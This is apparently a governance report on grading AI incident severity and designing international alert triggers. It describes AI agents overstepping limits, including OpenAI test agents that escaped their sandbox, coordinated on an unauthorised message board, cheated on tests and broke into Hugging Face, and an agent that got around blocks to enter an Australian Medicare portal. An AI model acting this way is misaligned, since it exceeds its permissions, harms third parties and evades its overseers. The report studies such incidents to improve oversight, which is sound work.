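| Disruption of a community or society, perhaps beyond its capacity to cope | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

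Near misses count as hazards. The definition of a disaster follows those of the UN and the Red Cross, and resembles Truby's definition of an AI emergency. None of the levels has a number attached, and Perset and Aranda accept that each jurisdiction may define "serious" differently, so two governments could call very different events "serious".

The scale linked to the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, does use numbers. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool in which a language model reads reports from the public AI Incident Database and rates the harm in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and harm to democratic norms. The ratings run from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), according to the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial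 Intelligence*, used a scale based on Mylius's work to survey 272 experts, and give these thresholds for the upper levels:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

Level 4 is so wide that it covers both a train crash and a major epidemic. A loss of $30 billion fits no level, and some experts put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion in their comments. The automated ratings are also rough. In Mylius's spot checks, the tool's rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents. That can be a very large error when a level covers a hundredfold range of losses.

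China grades network security incidents in four levels: particularly major, major, relatively major and general. The criteria include how long a service is down, how many people it affects, how much data leaks and how much money is lost. Under national reporting rules in force since November 2025, operators must report incidents in the top three levels. Most operators have four hours to do so, but operators of critical infrastructure have only one. For the top two levels, the officials who receive the report must pass it on to the national authorities within an hour.

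In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the guide as also having four severity levels and sorting incidents into ten categories taken from a national cybersecurity standard. The guide covers both cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with models. In China's system, unlike under INES, the level determines what an operator must do. This saves time, but gives an operator who grades its own incident a reason to choose "general".

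Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, grade only loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. They propose three degrees. A *deviation* does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

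In principle, the degree depends on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues measure both by economic cost. A deviation costs less than about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government set in 2011 for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event. They convert a cost of *D* dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

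score = 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Extinction, at about $550 trillion, scores 100. The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and an incident that costs $10 million scores 47.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found twelve scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. The least costly comes to about $30 billion, so none is classed as a deviation, although nearly all real incidents so far would presumably belong in that category. They also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so persistence adds no information. A model that had copied itself to hidden servers but not yet done any damage would be very hard to stop, yet this method would class it as a deviation because it had cost almost nothing. They acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect proxy.

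### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to hack got out of their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
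| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the system and resumes testing |
| From 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it traces the break-in to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had mostly been trying to cheat on their test.

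According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained limited private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the damage or how well the safeguards had worked, so a rater has to rely on OpenAI's information about both and guess at the cost.

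With that caution, the break-in might receive the following grades. The last row is an illustration, explained below.

| Scheme | Likely grade | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, actual harm | AI incident | Damage to another company's property |
| OECD, potential harm | Serious AI hazard | What agents with this access might have done |
| MIT-linked scale | 2 or 3 out of 5 | Financial loss and privacy |
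| China's four levels | One of the lower two | Limited data lost, no long disruption known |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, the lowest of three | Cost almost certainly under $1.4 billion |
| AI version of INES | 3 or 4 out of 7 | Failed containment |

The OECD's definition of property damage includes financial and reputational harm to organisations, so the break-in was clearly an incident, but it is debatable whether it was a serious one. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, and the EU's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's, but the company may have done so only as a precaution. The break-in caused no physical harm, but the investigation and repairs at two companies could easily have cost more than $1 million, which would rate a 3 for financial loss on the MIT-linked scale.

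The grade of deviation fits worst. Deviations are supposed to be easy to contain, but the agents regained internet access after OpenAI had repaired its system, and their unauthorised activity continued, on and off, for 68 days. It stopped soon after OpenAI understood what was happening. OpenAI's difficulty was in noticing the activity, and a measure based on cost does not reflect that.

### An illustration: INES criteria for AI

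A rater could grade the break-in on each of the three INES criteria and take the highest grade, as raters do for nuclear events. The levels below are only analogies, and nobody has agreed on them.

- **Harm outside the developer: 2.** The agents entered other organisations' systems and took some private data, but nobody is known to have been hurt. In INES terms, this is like a member of the public receiving well over the permitted dose without becoming ill.
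- **Barriers lost: 3 or 4.** The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could still stop the tests and quarantine the model. A 5, the maximum for this criterion, might be for a developer that can no longer shut its model down.
- **Safety layers weakened: 3, the maximum.** Isolation failed, and OpenAI was running the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for public products. One team had seen signs of the problem in late May, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not know what those signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these missed warnings as the main finding.

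The overall grade is therefore 3 or 4. In INES terms, that is the boundary between a serious incident and an accident.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards it uses for public products would have detected the agents' behaviour. This is reassuring about those products, but it should not lower the incident's severity rating, because those safeguards were switched off at the time.

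The break-in ranks near the bottom on damage-based schemes because it did little damage, and higher on schemes that count failed safeguards or possible harm. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and so did one of the three investigators, who added in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. If they are right, the warning mattered more than the damage, and a government that looked only at a damage-based grade would probably have ignored it.

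### No common unit of harm

INES uses a common unit to compare releases of different radioactive substances, but no such unit exists for AI incidents, which can kill people, expose private messages or distort elections.

Scales with several criteria imply exchange rates between them. The MIT-linked scale puts a single casualty at the bottom of Level 3 alongside a loss of $1 million. At the bottom of Level 5, it puts a million deaths alongside $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. California's definition of catastrophic risk pairs fifty casualties with $1 billion, or $20 million per casualty, which is 200 times the Level 5 figure. Presumably nobody meant to value lives this way. Mylius says the levels are not equivalent across categories. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which their scale groups with a million deaths, might belong with more than 100 million deaths.

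The levels also cannot be averaged. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses about 1,500 incidents from the MIT tracker, each with thirty severity ratings, and points out that the ratings give only an order. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the step from 2 to 3. Averaging a 4 for privacy and a 2 for physical harm therefore does not give a meaningful overall rating of 3.

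Taking the highest grade, as INES does, avoids adding or averaging grades. But somebody must still decide how serious a privacy breach has to be to belong on the same level as a death. INES already involves such a choice, because it puts a single death on the same level as a radioactive release of a certain size. Governments could negotiate similar equivalences for AI, as long as they recognise that these are political choices and not measurements.

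### Small harms to very many people

A chatbot that makes a million people slightly worse off may never cause an event that anyone would grade as serious. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that neither a flood of sexualised deepfakes nor psychological harm to chatbot users reached Level 4 in any category, though both reached Level 3 in several.

INES stops adding levels for extra victims once a hundred people have received low doses. Without such a limit, an AI scale could give absurd results. If every tenfold increase in victims added a level, an insult that a chatbot repeated to 10,000 people would rise from level 1 to level 5 and count as a catastrophe. But with the limit, a harm to 100 people gets the same grade as the same harm to 100 million, which is almost as absurd. Where to set the limit depends on whether many small harms can ever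 be as bad as one death, which people have long disagreed about.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The OECD's definition of a serious incident allows for a series of events, so several smaller incidents can together count as a serious one. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The Hugging Face case has the same problem. The METR investigation concentrated on one week in July, whereas OpenAI's timeline starts in May and includes the takeover of its own cluster. During those weeks the agents also entered an application that another company's customer was running. A grader who treated these events as separate incidents could give several of them a 2, but the whole sequence looks more like a 4.

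### The missing denominator

A count of AI harms means little unless we also know how many times harm could have occurred. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that reported harms could double in a year because systems fail more often, because people use them twice as much, or because people report failures more readily. Self-driving cars are the exception, since regulators can divide crashes by miles driven, whereas nobody knows how many deepfakes people make or how many hiring decisions AI influences.

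In healthcare, the rate of harm can be calculated with several denominators. Suppose that ten patients in a hospital come to harm in a month in which AI systems produce 200,000 outputs. Of these, 5,000 are recommendations that doctors respond to, and the systems are active in 1,000 patient visits. The rate of harm is 0.005% per output, 0.2% per decision or 1% per visit. All three rates are correct, and a supplier and a patients' group would probably quote different ones. None of them shows whether the AI caused the harm. Establishing that would require a comparison with patients treated without it.

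*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) classifies trends by harm per use, and warns that total harm can grow even as harm per use falls. If harm per use halves while use triples, total harm rises by half.

Grading the severity of a single break-in does not require knowing how many agents could have taken part, but judging how likely the next one is does. About 58% of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but all 1,200 were already breaking the rules by using the board. A better denominator would include all the agents that had the same opportunity and did not take it, and OpenAI describes unauthorised collaboration in training as rare.

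### What the system could have done

People rating a nuclear near miss can estimate the worst possible accident because a plant holds a known amount of radioactive material, which limits how much can escape. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a test of a model's capabilities, but the harm a model can do also depends on its tools, its permissions and how many copies are running. According to OpenAI, the agents at Hugging Face pooled their work and achieved far more than any one of them might have alone, so a test of a single agent would have underestimated the harm they could do together.

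Grading incidents by their worst possible outcome would not work either. Almost any failure of a very capable model could have been a disaster in some imaginable circumstances, so nearly every incident would get a high grade. INES avoids this problem by limiting how high a near miss can be graded. An AI scale would probably need a similar limit, though perhaps a higher one, because a patch or a new safeguard at one company does not make similar models elsewhere any safer.

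### Ways round the obstacles

One option is to use a separate scale for each type of harm. Medicine already has such a scale, from the World Health Organization, with five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), doctors used it to rate the harm that patients could suffer if an AI model repeated a colleague's mistake. Doctors can apply such a scale consistently because it covers only one type of harm, so they do not have to weigh deaths against privacy breaches.

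But ten separate grades are too many for a duty officer in another country to act on quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to send the highest grade and the number of categories that reached it. "Level 3 in four categories" would at least distinguish the deepfakes from an incident that did one kind of moderate harm.

Incidents could also be graded by which safeguards failed. The same test would apply whether the model could have designed a virus or emptied a bank account, and engineers can establish that a safeguard failed before anyone has counted the damage. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites precedents in other fields. In 2024, an American nuclear operator reported that a secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although harm was not imminent. US biosafety rules count any escape of an organism from containment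 as an incident, even a spill that makes nobody ill.

This works only if the developer had safeguards. A company that promises little has little to report. The 2025 proposal, which would define incidents by developers' safety claims, acknowledges that it would encourage developers to make as few claims as possible. Regulators would therefore need to set a minimum list of safeguards. Grading by safeguards also does not help with a chatbot that worsens its users' delusions while working as designed, or with a model that anyone can download and run without restrictions, so those cases still need a scale for harm.

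Uncertainty about the facts is the easiest obstacle to deal with, because a first grade can be provisional. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff would have seen an outage and a security problem inside the company, perhaps a Level 1 on the illustrative AI scale. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own agents, so the break-in might have had no AI grade. The disclosure on 21 July would have justified a provisional 3, and the reports of 26 August a 3 or a 4. OpenAI revised its account in this way, adding dated updates to its original announcement on 29 July and 26 August (OpenAI, 2026).

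A provisional grade for an AI incident should also include how sure officials are that AI was involved. Some of the classifications in the AI Incident Database already mark a cause as "known" or "potential", according to Sidhu and colleagues. The public could easily mistake a late increase in the grade for new damage, as it could have at Fukushima. Each revision should therefore have a date and a reason, so that people can tell whether the incident got worse or investigators only learned more about it.

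## What should trigger an international alert about an AI system?

Whether other governments need to hear about an incident depends on more than its severity. An AI failure in one hospital can kill people and remain a domestic matter, while the theft of a powerful model concerns every government even before anyone is hurt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for telling such cases apart. It compares the EU's and California's rules with those for health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear accidents, and reduces 27 candidate criteria to eight.

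### Eight gates and three outcomes

Assessors apply the criteria in a fixed order and stop as soon as one decides the outcome. They can *escalate* the incident to mobilise an international response, send an *alert* to offer other countries information or support, or *discard* the incident.

| Gate | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause the incident? | Continue, and note how sure this is | Discard, unless the evidence is weak |
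| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Is the event on the immediate-escalation list? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4 | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | Assess their combined harm | Assess it alone |
| 5 | Has harm reached Level 4 or 5 in any one category? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Does its spread call for international coordination? | Escalate or alert | Continue |
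| 7 | Will irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that could have reached Level 4 or 5, and could it happen elsewhere? | Alert | Discard |

The levels at gate 5 are those of the five-level scale linked to the MIT Risk Repository. The immediate-escalation list at gate 3 comes before any question about harm and has three entries:

- an AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
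- someone has taken the weights of a model that could greatly help people to misuse it, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained;
- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system or a network of agents.

These cases leave little time to intervene, and severe harm is likely if nobody does. A developer may discover that its model's weights were stolen but never learn what the thief did with them, so requiring proof of harm before an alert would delay it too long. The list resembles WHO's always-notify list but is harder to apply, because specialists may disagree about whether a chatbot's advice was "expert-level", whereas a laboratory can confirm smallpox.

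At Gate 6, assessors escalate if harm is confirmed in two or more countries. Otherwise, they ask whether the harm is still spreading, for example through products that share a faulty model or a technique that others can copy. If it is spreading across a border, they escalate when containment needs action in another country or the harm is irreversible. If neither applies, they send an alert.

Taken literally, the first step at gate 6 sets no minimum severity. If an AI booking system overcharges one customer in France and another in Belgium, the case escalates because the system has done harm in two countries. Requiring at least Level 2 or 3 would prevent such minor cases from escalating.

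### Adding up incidents with a shared cause

Gate 4 adapts a rule from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial companies. Under DORA, recurring incidents count as one major incident if they share a root cause, fall within six months and together meet the criteria for a major incident. One of the thresholds is a loss of more than €100,000. If the same fault costs a bank €40,000 three times in six months, the combined €120,000 passes that threshold, although no single failure does.

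Gomez and colleagues use shorter periods, which depend on what the AI incidents have in common:

| Shared cause | Example | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The same model, training data or software component | About 30 days |
| Contextual | The same kind of use, such as companion chatbots | About 60 days |
| Capability | Different models that develop the same harmful behaviour | About 90 days |

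The last two are longer because links between companies take time to spot. A developer can reliably check only for technical causes in its own systems. The other checks need a central body that receives reports from many developers.

Even 90 days looks too short, because developers sometimes find incidents long afterwards by searching old records. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025 for break-ins, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Gomez and colleagues encountered the same problem with a Russian influence campaign, whose parts investigators connected only months or years later. Their rules provide no way to reopen a period that has expired. Starting the period on the day somebody discovers the link would help.

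### Harm that nobody can undo

Gate 7 is for incidents that have stopped spreading but leave permanent damage. Assessors consider recovery in four layers:

1. **Containment.** Can someone stop the process that is doing harm? The answer is usually clear within hours.
2. **Control.** Can the responsible company direct, change or shut down the system again? This takes days or weeks to establish.
3. **Technical recovery.** Can engineers restore the model and its data to their earlier state? This takes weeks or months.
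4. **Social recovery.** Can markets, institutions and public trust return to how they were? It may take years to find out.

Each layer depends on the one before. If the company has lost control for good, assessors treat the later layers as irreversible too.

For each layer, *D* is the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Nobody knows *D* on the first day, so assessors use the highest value that fits the first reports. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the reasoning in a 1974 paper on environmental damage. Keeping options open is valuable when damage may be permanent and better information is on its way. Preparing for the worst does this because a government can stand down later but cannot recover time lost by relaxing too early.

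*D* also appears in a formula for the total cost of an incident:

*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

Here *C* is the basic cost for each person or organisation affected, *N* is their number, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new stable state. Suppose an incident affects 10,000 companies at $2,000 each, and reaching a new stable state costs another $1 million. If a quarter of the harm is permanent, the total cost is $6 million, and if all of it is, $21 million. First reports may not show which figure is closer to the actual cost.

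The gate makes little use of this. Its first question is whether *any* part of the harm is irreversible, and in almost every data leak some part is, because stolen information can't be taken back. The outcome therefore depends on the second question, whether the permanent harm has consequences abroad. The country that has to answer that question may know little about who else relies on the damaged system.

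### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the gates by running ten incidents through them and varying the details. Five were escalated, two led to alerts, and three were discarded.

| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Grok produces up to 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour, some of children | Escalate | Disputed (see below) |
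| Chatbots worsen users' psychological problems | Escalate | Disputed (see below) |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI-made news | Escalate | Combined severity |
| The same campaign plants propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity |
| Researchers find 1.5 million access tokens exposed at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Could be serious if repeated at scale |
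| Police in India disrupt an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| The Israeli army reportedly selects targets with AI | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI does not tell police about a user who later attacks a school in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

These incidents were chosen for variety, so the result is not evidence that half of all AI incidents would escalate. The data-poisoning case is also part of the influence campaign.

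The paper's treatment of the military case contradicts its own rules. It proposes that gate 2 should exclude no fields, but it discards this case for being military, despite estimating its severity at Level 5. Under the rule as written, the case would have been escalated, making the totals six escalations and two discards. The paper suggests that assessors could refer such cases to defence channels and keep a record, which is more realistic than expecting armies to report to a civilian body.

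The paper's accounts of the deepfake and chatbot cases also conflict. According to one passage, the severity gate caught the deepfakes once assessors had added them together. According to another, neither case reached Level 4 in any single category, and both escalated because the harm crossed borders. In the detailed record, the deepfakes have a combined Level 3. The chatbot case has a Level 4 but still goes on to gate 6, which a Level 4 should have made unnecessary.

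The second account is more convincing. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week showed risk factors such as signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT, and there were also reports of deaths. But assessors could reach the high casualty numbers of Level 4 only by counting people at risk as people harmed. The scale has no thresholds for distress or lost dignity, and it gives no extra weight to harm to children.

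Both cases escalate either way, but the reason matters because, if the severity gate does not work for psychological harm, escalation depends entirely on proving that the harm crossed a border. For the deepfakes, twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. For the chatbots, most of the documented cases were American, and harm elsewhere was inferred from the models' worldwide use. A popular chatbot sold in only one country could do the same damage without passing either gate.

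### Four faults in the design of existing rules

The paper identifies three faults that could cause rules to miss incidents, and a companion paper on the stress test adds a fourth.

An alert that requires confirmed harm may come too late to prevent it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) recommends tracing an incident step by step to find out who could see what, and when. A developer might see a chatbot help with a weapon but not the attack that follows. If the duty to report began with the attack, the developer would have nothing to report while a report could still prevent it.

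The second mistake is to assess each incident in isolation, which gate 4 is meant to correct. The third is to use legal categories that nobody can check quickly. An engineer responding to an incident overnight cannot determine whether a model has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The paper recommends that regulators agree beforehand on measurable criteria to use instead.

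The fourth is to treat every harm as an event with a beginning and an end. Chatbots cause psychological harm continuously, at a low rate, in many countries. Once assessors have found this harm, gate 6 stays open permanently. If they escalate it every week, people will start to ignore the alerts, but if they stop escalating, they may not notice when the harm gets worse.

The proposed remedy is to trigger an alert when the rate of harm changes abnormally. Banks treat fraud this way because some fraud happens every day and only an unusual rise calls for action. Developers would agree on what to count, then measure it continuously, and regulators would decide how large an increase requires a report.

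OpenAI's estimate was about 0.07% of weekly users. In a random sample of 100,000 users, that is 70 people, and in a typical week the count would vary by about 8 (√70) by chance. A trigger set at three times that variation above the average would fire at about 96 people. If the true rate rose to 0.10%, the expected count would be 100, so the trigger would probably fire within a week or two.

A slow increase is harder to catch. Anthropic found that moderate and severe cases of what it calls disempowerment, such as a distorted view of reality, became more common in Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. If a company recalculated its baseline every month, a rise spread over a year might never look abnormal, so the baseline should stay fixed until a regulator agrees to change it. Someone also has to decide whether the starting level was acceptable, which each company currently does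 for itself.

### Was it right to discard the ricin case?

In November 2025, police in India arrested several people over an alleged plot to use ricin. One of the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that he had used AI. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case at gate 1.

Under the paper's own rule, though, if AI's role is unclear and the evidence is incomplete, assessors should keep the incident provisionally while they find out more. The paper also asks whether gate 1 needs a "hold for investigation" status, which suggests some doubt.

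The doctor's training was enough to explain the incident, so a full international response would have been excessive. But if a chatbot had given him expert help, the case would have escalated immediately at gate 3, and anyone else could have asked the same chatbot the same questions. Whether it gave that help determines whether the case gets the lowest outcome or the highest, and the police or the chatbot's developer could check. A confidential request to the likely developers would take little effort, so under the warning rule even a small chance that AI was involved justifies it.

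Health officials, by contrast, treat an unknown cause as a reason to report. An AI rule could similarly have assessors wait, say, seven days and then send a low-level alert if nobody has ruled out AI as the cause. This would meet Truby's demand that suspected cases count, but it should apply only to severe events, because otherwise every unexplained computer failure would qualify.

### Safety claims and measured capabilities

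*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes a trigger based on a developer's own claims about its model. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Any event that weakens a claim would be an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, examine the model and require other developers to correct the same weakness.

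A near miss can set off this trigger, even if no one is harmed. But the regime is purely national, so the agency would have no duty to warn anyone abroad. The regime also covers only models the public can use, although the paper accepts that developers could write such cases for internal models too.

A trigger based on measured capabilities would require a report when a test shows that a model has passed a set level of skill, even if nothing has gone wrong. Companies already use such levels internally. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-4o "low" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in 2024, and o1 "medium" that December.

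A model keeps a capability once it has it, though, so this trigger can fire only once for each model and capability level. Other governments would learn that a dangerous model exists, but not that an incident has occurred. The information would be most useful during an incident, such as a theft of model weights. Assessors must know whether the stolen model could greatly help people who misuse it before they can escalate the theft. If the developer had registered the answer in advance, a duty officer could decide in minutes whether to escalate.

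### The four health questions, rewritten for AI

The following version of WHO's four questions is an illustration, and no organisation has proposed it. A government would notify other governments in confidence if it answered yes to at least two.

1. **Is the impact serious, or could it be?** Count injuries and losses, and also any control the system gained over computers that many people rely on.
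2. **Is the event unusual or unexpected?** Say yes if the system got around a block, if nobody told it to do what it did, or if the cause is unknown.
3. **Could the same thing happen in another country?** Look for targets abroad, for the same model in use elsewhere, and for a method that others could copy.
4. **Are other governments or companies likely to block the system or cut connections to it?** Past restrictions count, and so do enquiries from foreign officials.

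None of the eight gates matches the second question. Gomez and colleagues considered novelty but left it out because it is not sufficient on its own to justify escalation. It seems better to count a yes on novelty as one of the two needed, as the health rules do.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read program files and settings and created a small test file. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated statistics and no patients' medical histories.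 The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had met blocks telling it "no" and had found a way around them.

Documents that the government later gave to parliament supply most of these dates, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports.

| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
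| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

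The commonly quoted delay of 84 days, as in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), is counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The delay is 83 days if both dates are Australian. The breach went undetected for the first 54 days, and for the next 29 OpenAI knew about it but Australia did not.

A reporting duty could have removed only the second part, about a third of the total. On 12 August, OpenAI could have answered yes to the second question, because the agent had got around blocks. The answer to the third was also yes, because the agent had crossed a border and other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The answer to the first was debatable and the fourth unclear, but two yes answers are enough to require an alert. The health rules allow 48 hours to assess an event and 24 to notify, so on that timetable Australia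 would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email.

OpenAI waited because it wanted more facts. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The delay is a strong argument for a trigger that does not depend on the damage, because OpenAI was still trying to establish what the damage was.

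The rewritten questions may be too easy to satisfy. When an agent misbehaves, its behaviour is nearly always unexpected, and the same model is usually available in other countries, so almost any incident would get two yeses. An agent that sent one unauthorised email would qualify. It would be sensible to also require that the agent affected a computer or person outside the developer. There would still be plenty to report. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, which is a manageable number for confidential notifications but far too many for public alarms.

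### Which trigger would have fired, and when?

The Medicare incident took 97 days to become public, and incidents at Anthropic and Google took similarly long. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The delay for the earliest case was therefore three to four months. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian report from bzh.life, dates that test to May, so the delay was three to five months. The report also calls the Google case the first known of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest case apparently came before it. The dates alone do not show how long each company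 had known.

For Medicare, the triggers would have worked roughly as follows:

| Trigger | Would it have fired? | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues, immediate list | Probably not, since OpenAI could have stopped the agent | – |
| Gomez and colleagues, breach assessed alone | Probably not: limited harm in one country | – |
| Gomez and colleagues, grouped with Hugging Face | Yes, escalate | 12 August |
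| National security case | No, unless it covered internal models | 12 August |
| Measured capability | Perhaps, but with no mention of Medicare | Before the breach |
| Four rewritten questions | Yes, notify in confidence | 12 August |

The grouping rule makes a large difference because it counts the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins together. They began 23 days apart, within the 30-day period, and both involved OpenAI agents that lacked the usual safeguards. Between them they did harm in two countries, which is enough to pass gate 6. The immediate list is less helpful than it should be. OpenAI could have shut the agent down but did not know it had a reason to, so the list's third entry would be more useful if it also covered a developer that had failed to notice what its system was doing.

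Australia plans a broader trigger. After a review of the Medicare breach, its government accepted a recommendation to make AI companies immediately report misaligned behaviour by their models as well as cybersecurity incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The legislation is due in 2027. The number of reports will depend heavily on how "misaligned" is defined. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of runs, and if one run in a million counted as misaligned, each billion would produce a thousand reports.

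None of the triggers based on an incident could have fired before 12 August, because each starts with a person who knows what happened. An automatic alarm can fire without one. By October OpenAI was monitoring its models in real time during training and tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. As a result, Kwon said, the company had told the state of New South Wales about a new hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If OpenAI had had the same alarm in June and reported as quickly, Australia would have known about the Medicare breach by the 21st.

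## Who would receive an AI alert and coordinate the response?

When OpenAI finally told Australia about the Medicare breach, it emailed a public mailbox for security tips, and the prime minister's office did not hear until about nine days later. A better trigger would not have prevented that delay. The sender also needs a contact point staffed around the clock by someone who understands the message and can pass it to people who can act. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up such contact points for each other, and several other governments want a wider arrangement.

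### The line between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The two governments had last held such talks two years earlier, as Xiao points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In Manhattan on 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The proposal left out export controls on chips, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By the end of that week, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced an agreement.

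Each published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
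| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

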